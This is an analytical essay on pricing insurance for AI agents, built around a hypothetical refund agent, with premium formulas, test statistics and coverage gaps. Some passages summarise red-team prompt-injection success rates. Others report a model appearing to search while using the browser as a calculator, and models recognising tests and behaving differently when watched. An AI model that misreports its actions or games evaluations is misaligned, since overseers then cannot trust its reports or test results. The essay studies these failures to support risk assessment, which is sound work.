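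AIUC's quarterly updates should reduce this problem, but they can't remove it, because attackers change their behaviour in response to the agent and a fixed list of tests does not. A customer who fails to get an improper refund can try again with a different story. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

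That is about 10 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. A failure rate per attempt does not show whether the shop blocks a customer after repeated suspicious requests, so an insurer needs to find that out as well.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an experiment in which researchers chose 4,700 successful attacks from the competition and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt at each of 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of them, depending on the model, and with ten attempts at each, on nearly all of them for most models. These rates are higher than an ordinary fraudster would achieve because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, though a fraudster can also copy such attacks from the internet.

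Attackers can also change the mix of conversations. In the earlier example, the agent faced 2,000 attempts to trick it and failed 100. Suppose someone publishes a working method and the number of attempts rises to 50,000. At the same 5 percent rate, the agent would fail 2,500 times, and probably more because the new attempts would use the method that works. A retest with the old prompts would find nothing new, because the agent itself would not have changed.

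Even so, a competition can overstate the danger. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, and a real attacker would rarely know that much. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-step attacks, not as the frequency of attacks in the real world. They did not test attackers who could adapt over several turns.

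### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

All these problems could be small in practice. The best way to find out is to predict a failure rate from tests, release the system and then measure the rate among real users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several versions of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT. Their method works as follows:

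1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a grading model to count how often the reply contains each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

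Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method was good at telling common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think this happened mainly because their test environment differed from the real one.

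The comparison with adversarial tests is more relevant to AIUC-1. OpenAI also tests its models on challenging prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half between versions, these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while simulated conversations predicted it 92 percent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Certification tests may do better or worse, but nobody has published a similar check on them.

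The researchers also tried simply predicting that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method did not beat this overall, though it did better in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. An underwriter therefore has reason to value the shop's own records. If the refund agent made wrong refunds in 0.1 percent of last quarter's conversations and nothing has changed, that figure may be as good an estimate as any test would give. Testing is most useful for a new agent, or after the shop installs a new model.

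The comparison has several limits. Williams and colleagues were testing their own employer's models. They used the same grading model before and after release, so if it consistently missed a kind of misbehaviour, both rates would leave it out and the prediction would look accurate. They also excluded traffic from businesses that connect to OpenAI's models through their own software, which is how a shop's refund agent would normally work.

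Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change the world outside the conversation. The shop can't test a new model by letting it issue real refunds. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, using records of earlier tool calls and a copy of the code. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With a less detailed simulation, it chose the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time. The shop could build something similar from old orders and payment records, but it would need to check the simulation against its own results, because the experiment used work by OpenAI's employees.

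An outside auditor may not have access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time. Old public conversations are therefore of some use for assessing a general chatbot, but they don't include questions about this shop's returns policy.

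### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell by having it classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

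Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the work. The model's written reasoning referred to being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases in tests designed to find deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. The researchers judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

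For the refund agent, the clue might be a customer called Test User or an order number that doesn't exist. If the model then follows the refund rules more strictly than it would for a real customer, the measured failure rate will be too low. More tests of the same kind would only make the underwriter more confident in the wrong number. According to Limebear, AIUC tests the production system, which removes some clues, but an unusual story about a fraudulent refund could still look like a test.

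This problem affects simulated conversations less because they begin with real ones. In the OpenAI study, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. An auditor could run the same check on certification tests by mixing them with real conversations and having a model sort them. If the model can easily tell them apart, the underwriter should trust a low failure rate less.

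### Failures too rare for the tests to catch

Even a perfect sample of 5,835 conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000. At one million conversations a year, the shop should expect ten such failures a year.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict such failures before any occur. A language model can give different answers to the same message, so a single pass does not mean that the message is safe. If a particular story about a lost parcel produces a wrong refund in three runs out of 100, a tester who tries it once will see a pass 97 percent of the time. The researchers instead estimate the probability *p* that each test message produces a failure. They take the ten messages with the highest probabilities and convert each to a score:

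ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score that only one message in *n* exceeds tends to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten messages, then extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst message in a much larger set will be.

The researchers tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is impressive for an event that hasn't happened yet, but a tenfold error is large for an insurer. A premium based on ten serious failures a year would be far too low if the true number were 100.

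The method also assumes that test messages and real messages come from the same source, so it can't correct for unrepresentative tests or attackers who adapt. Its most practical lesson for an auditor is to run the worst-looking tests many times instead of once. An agent that passes a test 100 times out of 100 is safer than one that passes 97 times, but a single run would usually give both the same result.

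### Ranking agents, setting a minimum and estimating a rate

The evidence supports using certification tests to rank agents when their failure rates differ widely and they take the same tests under the same scoring rules. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models to attack, but they didn't know the models' names, and uneven effort is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference.

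A small gap between two agents, however, may be due to luck. If one agent fails 12 of 5,835 independent tests and another fails 20, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. If they fail 12 and 30, the chance is less than one in 100. The ranking also applies only to what the tests measured. An agent that resists fraudsters well may still give customers the wrong returns policy, so an insurer that mainly covers ordinary mistakes should not give it a discount for resisting attacks.

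Tests are also well suited to setting a minimum standard. An insurer that wants to refuse agents with a failure rate above 1 percent does not need to know the exact rate. About 300 independent tests without a failure are enough to rule out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, for the kind of conversation tested. If adversarial tests show that a simple trick obtains a refund in half of all attempts, the insurer can refuse the agent without estimating how many customers will try it.

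Estimating an absolute rate requires tests that include a random sample of the shop's own conversations, and the estimate applies only while the agent keeps roughly the same job. Xu, Dai and colleagues argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that an insurer can learn a rate only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent's past work may be nothing like its next task. They also tried to predict failure from records of what coding agents had done. Given one failed run and one successful run, their risk score identified the failed one about 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A more complex model that learned from the sequence of tool calls reached only about 68 percent. Detailed logs are therefore useful, but so far only weak evidence of which runs will fail.

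For the refund agent, a careful underwriter could replay a few thousand ordinary conversations, compare the result with the shop's records of real mistakes, and treat attempted fraud separately. If that produced an estimate of 1,100 failures a year that could be off by a factor of five, the true number could be from 220 to 5,500.

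## Calculating the premium

An underwriter who has estimated how often the refund agent fails still has to put a price on those failures. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for this:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

It is not public whether any carrier working with AIUC prices policies this way. But AIUC led the study, so the formula is the best available guide to how AIUC thinks an audit should affect the price.

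Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected loss, the average amount the insurer will pay in a year. The next three terms adjust that amount. For example, a system-features term of 1 would leave it unchanged, and 0.9 would reduce it by 10 percent. Dividing the result by one minus the profit margin gives a premium that includes the insurer's profit.

| Term | For the refund agent | What an audit can add |
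|---|---|---|
| Severity | What a claim costs | Red teaming shows how bad a failure can get |
| Probability | The chance that a conversation leads to a claim | Performance evaluations estimate how often the agent fails |
| Exposure | One million conversations a year | Very little, unless the auditor also checks usage records |
| System features | Refund limit, staff approval, grounding check | Confirmation that the safeguards exist and work |
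| Sector | Online retail | Nothing |
| Accumulation loading | The chance that one fault hits many insured shops at once | The name of the foundation model the agent depends on |

The severity of a loss is easier to estimate than its probability, because people already make many of the mistakes that AI agents make. Trout and colleagues point out that a company faces much the same lawsuit whether a chatbot or an employee reproduces copyrighted text. But public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost, so insurers will have to rely mainly on their own claims data.

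Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. This works badly for agents, since a large retailer may use one only to summarise internal documents while a small shop lets its agent handle every refund. Trout and colleagues prefer a direct measure of use, such as the number of requests the agent sends to its foundation model.

The system-features term resembles how insurers price wildfire risk for a house, by considering the slope of the land, the usual wind and how much brush grows nearby. Trout and colleagues argue that an agent's features are easier to confirm than a hillside's. That is true of a refund limit, but less true of how well a prompt-injection filter works.

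### A premium for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has handled 5,835 independent, ordinary test conversations without a failure. As calculated earlier, the best estimate is then 86 failures per million conversations and the 95 percent upper bound is 514. The underwriter needs three more numbers, and the ones used here are assumptions rather than market data:

- 2 percent of failures lead to a claim.
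- The average claim costs the insurer $5,000, including legal costs.
- Expenses and profit take 30 percent of the premium.

Each failure then adds 2 percent of $5,000, or $100, to the expected loss. With one million conversations a year, 86 failures give an expected loss of $8,600 and 514 give $51,400. Dividing by 0.7 gives premiums of about $12,300 and $73,400.

Both calculations use the same agent, work and test results. Statistical uncertainty alone makes one price six times the other, even though the agent passed all of almost 6,000 tests. The $40,000 premium used in earlier examples falls between the two prices and would suit an agent that fails 280 times a year.

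The assumptions matter just as much. The range becomes far wider if the share of failures that lead to a claim and the average cost of a claim could each be half or double the figures above.

| Failures a year | Share leading to a claim | Cost per claim | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 1% | $2,500 | $2,150 | $3,100 |
| 86 | 2% | $5,000 | $8,600 | $12,300 |
| 514 | 2% | $5,000 | $51,400 | $73,400 |
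| 514 | 4% | $10,000 | $205,600 | $293,700 |

No test of the agent would narrow the second and third columns. Whether a wrong refund becomes a claim depends on whether anyone notices it, how much of the cost the shop bears itself and whether a lawyer takes the case. The underwriter would have to learn this from claims.

Most shops will also have weaker evidence than 5,835 ordinary conversations. The careful estimate from earlier was 1,100 failures a year, which could be off by a factor of five in either direction. At $100 per failure, the premium would be about $157,000, with a range from $31,400 to $786,000.

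An insurer with many policies might still charge each shop its best estimate, expecting to overcharge some and undercharge others so that the errors partly cancel. This works if the errors are due to luck, but if every agent took the same unrealistic tests, the estimates are likely to all be wrong in the same direction. An insurer that charges $12,300 for an agent that really fails 514 times a year can expect to lose money on that policy every year until it corrects the premium.

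### Where the formula can mislead

An underwriter using the formula can easily credit the same safeguard twice. In the earlier example, the refund agent gave eight false answers to 1,000 test questions after the shop tightened its grounding check, which meant an expected loss of $32,000 a year. That figure already includes the check's benefit, because the check was on during the test. If the underwriter then takes off 20 percent for the check, the estimate falls to $25,600, leaving the insurer $6,400 a year short.

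A separate discount makes sense for a safeguard that the tests could not trigger. For example, the shop might have an alarm that stops the agent after ten suspicious refunds in an hour. Testers who examine one conversation at a time will never set it off, but it could greatly reduce the shop's losses on a bad day.

An underwriter who looked only at test results could also miss differences in how well agents resist new attacks. Trout and colleagues contrast filters that try to recognise prompt injections with CaMeL, a design that keeps the instructions an agent follows separate from the data it reads. Two agents, one with each defence, might both resist every attack in this quarter's tests, so the underwriter would charge both the same. But the filter could still fail against an attack nobody has tried, whereas CaMeL rules out some kinds of attack by design.

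The sector term can also count the sector twice. If the underwriter took the $5,000 average claim from retail cases, the severity term already reflects the sector. Because the formula multiplies its terms, errors compound. If six terms are each 25 percent too high, the premium is almost four times what it should be.

Expenses are missing altogether. With a profit margin of 5 percent, the formula as printed turns the $8,600 expected loss into a premium of about $9,050. The extra $450 is all profit, so nothing remains to pay the underwriter, the broker's commission or the tax on premiums. The 30 percent used above avoids this by covering expenses and profit together, but insurers usually separate the costs that are the same for every policy from those that rise with the premium:

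premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expenses − profit)

The last two terms are shares of the premium. Suppose it costs $6,000 to review the refund agent's audit report and issue the policy, and commission, tax and profit take 20 percent of the premium. The premium would then be $18,250 for the agent with 86 expected failures and $71,750 for the one with 514. The second agent has about six times as many expected failures, but its premium is only about four times as high because both policies cost the same to prepare. The cost of a thorough audit review can therefore use up much of the saving that a good result should bring.

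### Combining an agent's results with the class average

An underwriter doesn't have to rely only on one agent's tests. Insurers have long used credibility weighting, which blends a policyholder's own record with the average for similar policyholders. Applied to test results, it works like this:

estimated failure rate = *Z* × the agent's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × the class average

The weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the amount of evidence. A common version is:

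*Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *k* is the number of tests at which the agent's own results and the class average get equal weight. *k* is small when agents in the class differ widely, because the average then predicts any one agent's results poorly, and large when they are nearly alike.

Suppose customer-service agents average 1,000 failures per million conversations, and an agent's rate typically differs from that average by about 1,000 per million. Then *k* is about 1,000. The next table shows how the refund agent's price changes if the agent passes every test, using the same $100 per failure and 30 percent for expenses and profit.

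| Independent tests, all passed | Weight on the agent's own results | Estimated failures per million | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 | $142,900 |
| 100 | 9% | 909 | $129,900 |
| 387 | 28% | 721 | $103,000 |
| 5,835 | 85% | 146 | $20,900 |

The third row matters because, as shown earlier, 5,835 tests can be only as informative as 387 independent ones if many are versions of the same story. The shop's premium would then be $103,000 instead of $20,900, despite the same perfect score. A shop confident in its agent therefore has good reason to pay for more varied tests.

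With few tests, an insurer can also undercharge for a bad agent. An agent that fails 5,000 times per million conversations has a 61 percent chance of passing all 100 tests. If it passes, its premium is $129,900, but its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A vendor who suspects its agent is this unreliable has an incentive to buy the policy without asking for more tests.

Credibility weighting needs a class average, and nobody has enough claims to calculate one for AI agents. AIUC could calculate average failure rates from the tests it runs on its clients, which would at least show how much agents differ. The result would depend on which agents it counted as similar. A shop's refund agent could be grouped with customer-service agents, agents that can pay out money or certified agents, and those groups could have very different averages. If agents in the class differed by only about 200 failures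 per million instead of 1,000, *k* would be about 25,000. Even 5,835 clean tests would then reduce the estimate only to 811 failures per million.

Claims would add to this evidence slowly. A traditional rule in American insurance gives full weight to a policyholder's own claims only after about 1,082 of them. The refund agent, with 86 failures a year, would produce fewer than two claims, which would get a weight of about 4 percent. Test results have an advantage over claims because they arrive in the thousands, provided the tests resemble the agent's work.

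### Pricing from a record of the agent's actions

Xu and colleagues propose much more detailed pricing. They argue that an insurer should price each combination of customer, task and trace (the record of what the agent did), because the same agent can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Their examples range from an analyst who only reads files, with about $2,000 at stake, to a financial operation with $250,000 at stake.

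Their method works out the risk in a trace as follows:

1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading a file, changing a database or making a payment.
2. It scores the action on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened and how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss.
3. It multiplies the score for irreversibility by a weighted sum of the others. Reading a file therefore scores zero, however uncertain the agent was.
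4. It combines the average score of all the actions with the average of the worst fifth, so that many harmless steps can't hide one dangerous one.
5. It converts the result into a probability of a claim, using a curve whose position and steepness the insurer can adjust.

The expected cost of a claim to the insurer is then:

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the probability of a claim and *S* is the size of the loss. *D* is the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and *C* is the limit. The policyholder also pays a share ρ of what remains, and *v* reduces the payout when the records may not prove that the agent was responsible. E is the average over all possible losses.

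Suppose each of the refund agent's failures has a 2 percent chance of causing a $5,000 loss. If the shop pays a $2,000 deductible and 20 percent of the remaining $3,000, and *v* is 0.9, these contract terms reduce the insurer's expected cost per failure from $100 to $43 without any change in the agent.

Xu and colleagues work through the case of a coding agent that has to repair a program and update a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check something. The ninth runs the update without a trial run, and it accounts for nearly all the risk. The method puts the probability of a claim at 22.1 percent and, with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss at $6,453. The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes and a fixed fee for administration:

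premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases + $50

The average loss in the worst cases is $18,327, so the premium comes to $12,324, almost twice the expected loss. This is more realistic than dividing by a profit margin, because an insurer needs money for bad years as well as average ones. But premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 percent of the portfolios that Xu and colleagues simulated with this formula. Raising the multiplier on the worst cases from 0.3 to 1 increased that to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers were willing to buy. The simulated insurers had no outside capital or reinsurance, so a real one would fail less often.

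The same scores can trigger a review before the agent acts. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80, which is clearly worth paying before the database update. When they applied this rule to 1,000 real records of coding agents, it sent 18.8 percent of the runs for review and reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. Reviewing every deletion, database change and payment instead required checking more runs and prevented less loss. Accurate pricing alone prevented no losses, because it only changes who pays for the damage.

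### What the simulated results support

In 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every user of a product the same price led to an average difference of $17,700 per task between the price and the true expected loss. Trace pricing reduced that error to $569. Under the flat price, customers with low-risk work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

An insurer could correct most of that unfairness just by asking what kind of work the agent does, without reading any traces. In the simulation, the expected claim cost was $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for a coding task, $1,300 for web or support work and $300 for a document task, with an overall average of $19,900. Subtracting each from the average gives almost exactly the overpayments and underpayments that Xu and colleagues report.

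The remaining accuracy is partly built into the simulation. For each task, the simulator draws a hidden probability of failure. It creates the agent's actions by adding small random errors to that probability, and calculates the true expected loss by multiplying the same probability by an average cost. The trace therefore gives the method a close approximation of the probability that determines the true loss. This helps explain why the method's estimates ranked the simulated tasks in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.948.

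Real records are much less informative. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the method picked the failed run from a pair 63.7 percent of the time. The combined risk score alone did so 54.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Adjusting the curve that turns the score into a probability can't explain the improvement, because it doesn't change which run has the higher score. The method presumably also uses other details from the traces. These runs show whether an agent finished its coding task, not whether it caused an insured loss.

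Xu and colleagues also tested the prices on the 1,000 real coding records, leaving out one type of customer at a time. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding companies and from $2,558 to $10 for read-only customers. But fixed rules had assigned each record a customer type and calculated the loss from the actions in it, and nobody had lost or claimed this money. The prices came from much of the same information, so the small errors mostly show that one set of rules can reproduce another.

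To check the rules, an expert reviewed 300 labelled records and accepted 295 of the labels unchanged. This suggests that obvious mistakes, such as treating a harmless file search as a payment, are rare. However, the expert started from suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely. The expert fully endorsed the reason given for the loss in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review could not check whether a loss labelled $20,000 would really cost that much.

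The estimate of the scale of losses relies on 31 public incidents, including the Air Canada chatbot case ($812) and a cyberattack on a medical payments company ($2.3 billion). These incidents show that financial and infrastructure failures can cause enormous losses, but not how often an agent will cause such a failure.

The default settings can also greatly overstate the risk when failures are rare. Under them, even an agent that only reads files has a 4.7 percent probability of failure, which is about 550 times the refund agent's best estimate of 86 failures per million conversations. An insurer can adjust the curve using examples with known outcomes, and Xu and colleagues expect a small set to be enough. But at the refund agent's rate, a few hundred conversations would probably contain no failures, so the shop would need far more.

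The results therefore give an insurer good reason to price by the kind of work and the value at stake, and some reason to record which actions an agent can't undo. They don't justify charging one shop $12,300 and another $13,000 because of small differences in their traces. Xu and colleagues likewise offer their numbers for comparing pricing policies, not as final rates.

### Why the method needs a defined role

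Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before detailed pricing beats a flat price. In simplified form, it gives a lower limit on the reduction in pricing error:

improvement ≥ Δ − *M* × √[(*d* log *n* + log(1/δ)) ÷ *n*]

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how much expected losses differ among users of the same product. If every user has the same expected loss, Δ is zero and detailed pricing has no benefit. Here *n* is the number of past tasks, *d* is the number of features the insurer uses to describe each task, and *M* grows with the square of the largest possible claim.

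The second part of the formula is the penalty for learning from limited data. With few tasks, this penalty is larger than Δ and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ignoring logarithms, the number of tasks needed is proportional to *M*² × *d* ÷ Δ². It doubles if the number of features doubles, and grows 16-fold if the largest possible claim doubles while Δ stays the same. This is a good reason to begin with low limits.

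A defined role keeps *d* small. If the refund agent takes at most 20 steps and the insurer records five features of each, there are at most 100 features. A general-purpose agent that might write code and trade shares on the same day has no such limit. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should cover agents in defined roles and wait before covering open-ended ones.

The theorem supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that a certain amount of data is enough, but it doesn't show that less would fail. An insurer could also describe a general-purpose agent with a short list of features, and Xu and colleagues accept that predicting its losses may be possible. They object on practical grounds, because a customer couldn't tell which activities the premium covered and a claims adjuster couldn't explain a task's price.

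The theorem also assumes that past and future tasks come from the same source. If the shop replaces the foundation model, its old traces come from a different agent. A defined role doesn't solve this, so the insurer would have to give the old traces less weight until enough new ones arrive.

### Certificates, scores and usage

An insurer can let an audit affect the premium in simple ways. It could give every certified agent the same percentage discount, or use a schedule in which a better score earns a lower rate. It could also charge by use, perhaps at a fixed rate per thousand conversations.

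Suppose an insurer covers three certified shops. The first handles one million conversations a year and expects 86 failures. The second handles the same number but expects 514 failures. The third has the same failure rate as the first but handles three million conversations a year. In each case in the table, the insurer collects the same total, enough to cover all the expected losses and leave 30 percent for expenses and profit.

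| Pricing method | Careful shop | Careless shop | Careful shop with three times the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat certificate discount | $40,900 | $40,900 | $40,900 |
| Score only | $24,600 | $73,400 | $24,600 |
| Usage only | $24,500 | $24,500 | $73,500 |
| Score and usage | $12,300 | $73,400 | $36,900 |

The flat discount might appear on the bill as 15 percent off a list price of $48,100, but it doesn't distinguish between the three shops. Its main advantage is low cost, since the insurer only has to confirm that each certificate is valid. For small policies, that saving may be worth more than a precise price.

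A schedule can separate careless companies from careful ones if the score predicts losses. Trout and colleagues suggest a composite score for agents based on how current their safeguards are, how well the operator monitors them, how they perform under stress tests and how well the company manages AI. They point to the fire-service ratings described earlier and to a similar American system that collects more than 1,200 pieces of data on how well communities enforce building codes. As evidence that such schedules work, they cite a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every dollar spent. This finding is strong evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show that each step in the score corresponds to the right difference in price.

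A composite score for agents would be particularly hard to design, because someone has to decide how much a good incident plan should offset a poor result on a hallucination test. A shop could raise its score by improving whichever part was cheapest to improve. Insurers could limit this by using the measured failure rate directly and scoring only what tests can't measure.

Usage-based pricing deals with a different problem, which is that the third shop needs to pay more even though its agent is no worse. Trout and colleagues compare it to car insurance that tracks how a customer drives. They expect it to make cover affordable for companies that use agents lightly and would be overcharged by a flat price.

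Token counts are easy to obtain because foundation model developers usually bill by the token, a short piece of text. But a grounding check that uses a second model also consumes tokens, so if the premium were based on token counts, a shop that added the check would pay more for making its agent safer. The number of conversations or the total value of refunds would be a better basis for the refund agent's premium.

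Xu and colleagues take usage-based pricing furthest by letting the price change while the agent works. It falls if the agent only reads files and rises before an irreversible action. In their database example, the estimated risk starts at 4.7 percent, reaches 5.9 percent when the agent edits the program and jumps to 22.6 percent when it runs the update, so the price would increase almost fivefold over the session. They add a rule to stop customers from restarting a session just before an expensive step. Such a price would track risk closely if the estimates were accurate, but a shop that wants a predictable annual bill might prefer to pay somewhat more for a fixed premium.

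### How large the discounts are

Older kinds of insurance suggest how much a good inspection might save. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25 percent to customers with excellent security, such as reliable backups and logins that need more than a password. They also report that nuclear insurance premiums differ by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, citing Gudgel (2023), *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*. Both figures are maximums, so a typical discount is presumably smaller.

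Nuclear insurers also collect their evidence differently from AIUC. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes on-site inspections that provide information for underwriting and rating and protect the interests of the companies that bear the risk. These inspections are separate from those of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, and the industry's own monitoring body. The insurer can afford them because the policies are so large. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that plant owners buy $500 million of private cover for liability outside the plant. A premium of $12,300 is too small to pay for a team of engineers to examine a refund agent.

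These discounts are small compared with the uncertainty in the refund agent's price. Using 86 expected failures instead of 514 reduces the premium by 83 percent, more than three times the largest cyber discount. An insurer that offered 25 percent off for a certificate would be cautious, which is sensible when it doesn't know how much safer certified agents are.

Even a 25 percent discount for certified agents would be very hard to justify by testing. Their expected losses would have to be about 25 percent lower than those of uncertified agents, if expenses fall in proportion. At these failure rates, that means 386 failures per million conversations instead of 514. To detect that difference reliably between two agents, testers would need more than 400,000 ordinary conversations with each. An insurer could compare groups of agents instead, but until it does, the size of the discount is largely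 a commercial decision.

The discount is also unlikely to pay for the certificate. AIUC's annual charge ranges from five to six figures, while 25 percent off a $73,400 premium saves the shop $18,350. If certification costs $50,000, the premium would have to reach $200,000 for the discount to cover it. Most shops of this size would need another reason to get certified, such as a large customer that insists on it or a policy they can't buy without it.

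## Reading the premium as a measure of safety

When AIUC launched, Fortune described its policies as having "pricing that reflects how safe the system is". Suppose an underwriter has overcome the difficulties above and knows exactly what the insurer will pay out for the refund agent. The premium would then equal those payments plus the insurer's expenses and profit. It could still be a poor measure of the harm the agent does, because the insurer pays for only part of that harm.

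### How a limit hides the largest losses

Suppose agent A has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and agent B has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss. Each has a policy with a $1 million limit. The insurer's expected payment is 1 percent of $1 million, or $10,000 a year, for each agent. An insurer with perfect information would therefore charge both the same premium, even though the expected total loss is $10,000 a year for agent A and $1 million a year for agent B.

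| Limit | Expected insured loss, agent A | Expected insured loss, agent B | Share of agent B's expected loss that the insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1% |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| $50 million | $10,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| $100 million | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% |

AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million, so even its largest policy would leave out half of agent B's expected loss. The company running agent B would have to pay the rest, and victims would go uncompensated once the company's money ran out. A company with $5 million in assets also has little reason to buy $100 million of cover, because it can't lose more than it has. A small company can therefore pay a low premium even if its agent is very dangerous.

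A buyer can learn more by asking for quotes at two limits. If the limit rises from $1 million to $10 million, agent A's premium should hardly change, but agent B's should rise about tenfold. The difference between an agent's two quotes shows how likely the insurer thinks a very large loss is. However, very large losses are the hardest to estimate.

### Harm the insurer never pays for

Exclusions vary so much that two AI policies may cover different risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. In their public materials, Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines, Armilla emphasises hallucinations, and the cyber insurer Coalition emphasises deepfakes. A company that pays little for deepfake cover doesn't necessarily have a safer agent than one that pays more for hallucination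 cover. The researchers worked from public descriptions, not signed policies, so they treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound.

Some harm may fall outside every policy a company holds. Rosanes reports that the standard exclusion for generative AI lets insurers remove bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies. Suppose the shop sells cleaning products, and its agent tells a customer to mix two that together give off a poisonous gas. A general liability policy with that exclusion would not pay for the customer's injury, and neither would an AI policy that covers only financial losses. Armilla says its own AI policy now includes general liability cover. If so, that policy should cost more than a purely financial one for the same agent.

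In other cases the victim can't establish who is liable. Rosanes notes that a business may blame the agent's developer, while the developer says the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Xu and colleagues add that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for the wider losses their products cause. The pricing method Xu and colleagues propose correctly predicts smaller payouts when an agent's records are weak, because it estimates only what the insurer will pay. But if two agents are equally harmful, the one with worse records could get the lower price, unless the insurer insists on good records.

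Many victims never sue. Suppose the refund agent underpays 10,000 customers by $8 each. They lose $80,000 in total, but few will notice, and none will hire a lawyer over $8. Unless someone brings a class action, the insurer pays nothing. If the agent instead overpays 10,000 customers by $8 each, the shop loses $80,000, which it will probably notice and may be insured against. An insurer would therefore have more reason to make the shop fix overpayments than underpayments.

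Liability premiums can also fall without any reduction in harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. They cite evidence that insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. If the shop changed its terms to stop customers from suing as a group, its expected claims might fall, but its agent would make just as many mistakes.

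The premium also leaves out harm that falls within the deductible, and how much it leaves out depends on how the policy counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, note that an insurer could treat an AI tool's repeated errors as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many separate claims.

Suppose the refund agent makes the same false promise to 500 customers, each promise costs the shop $1,000, and the deductible is $10,000 per claim. If the promises count as 500 separate claims, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays $490,000. With larger losses, the insurer can pay more for separate claims. If each promise cost $20,000 and the limit were $1 million per claim, the insurer would pay $5 million for separate claims but only $1 million for a single claim.

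Courts have long struggled to decide whether related losses count as one event or several. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should state when related errors count as a single loss, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset do.

### What competition adds or removes

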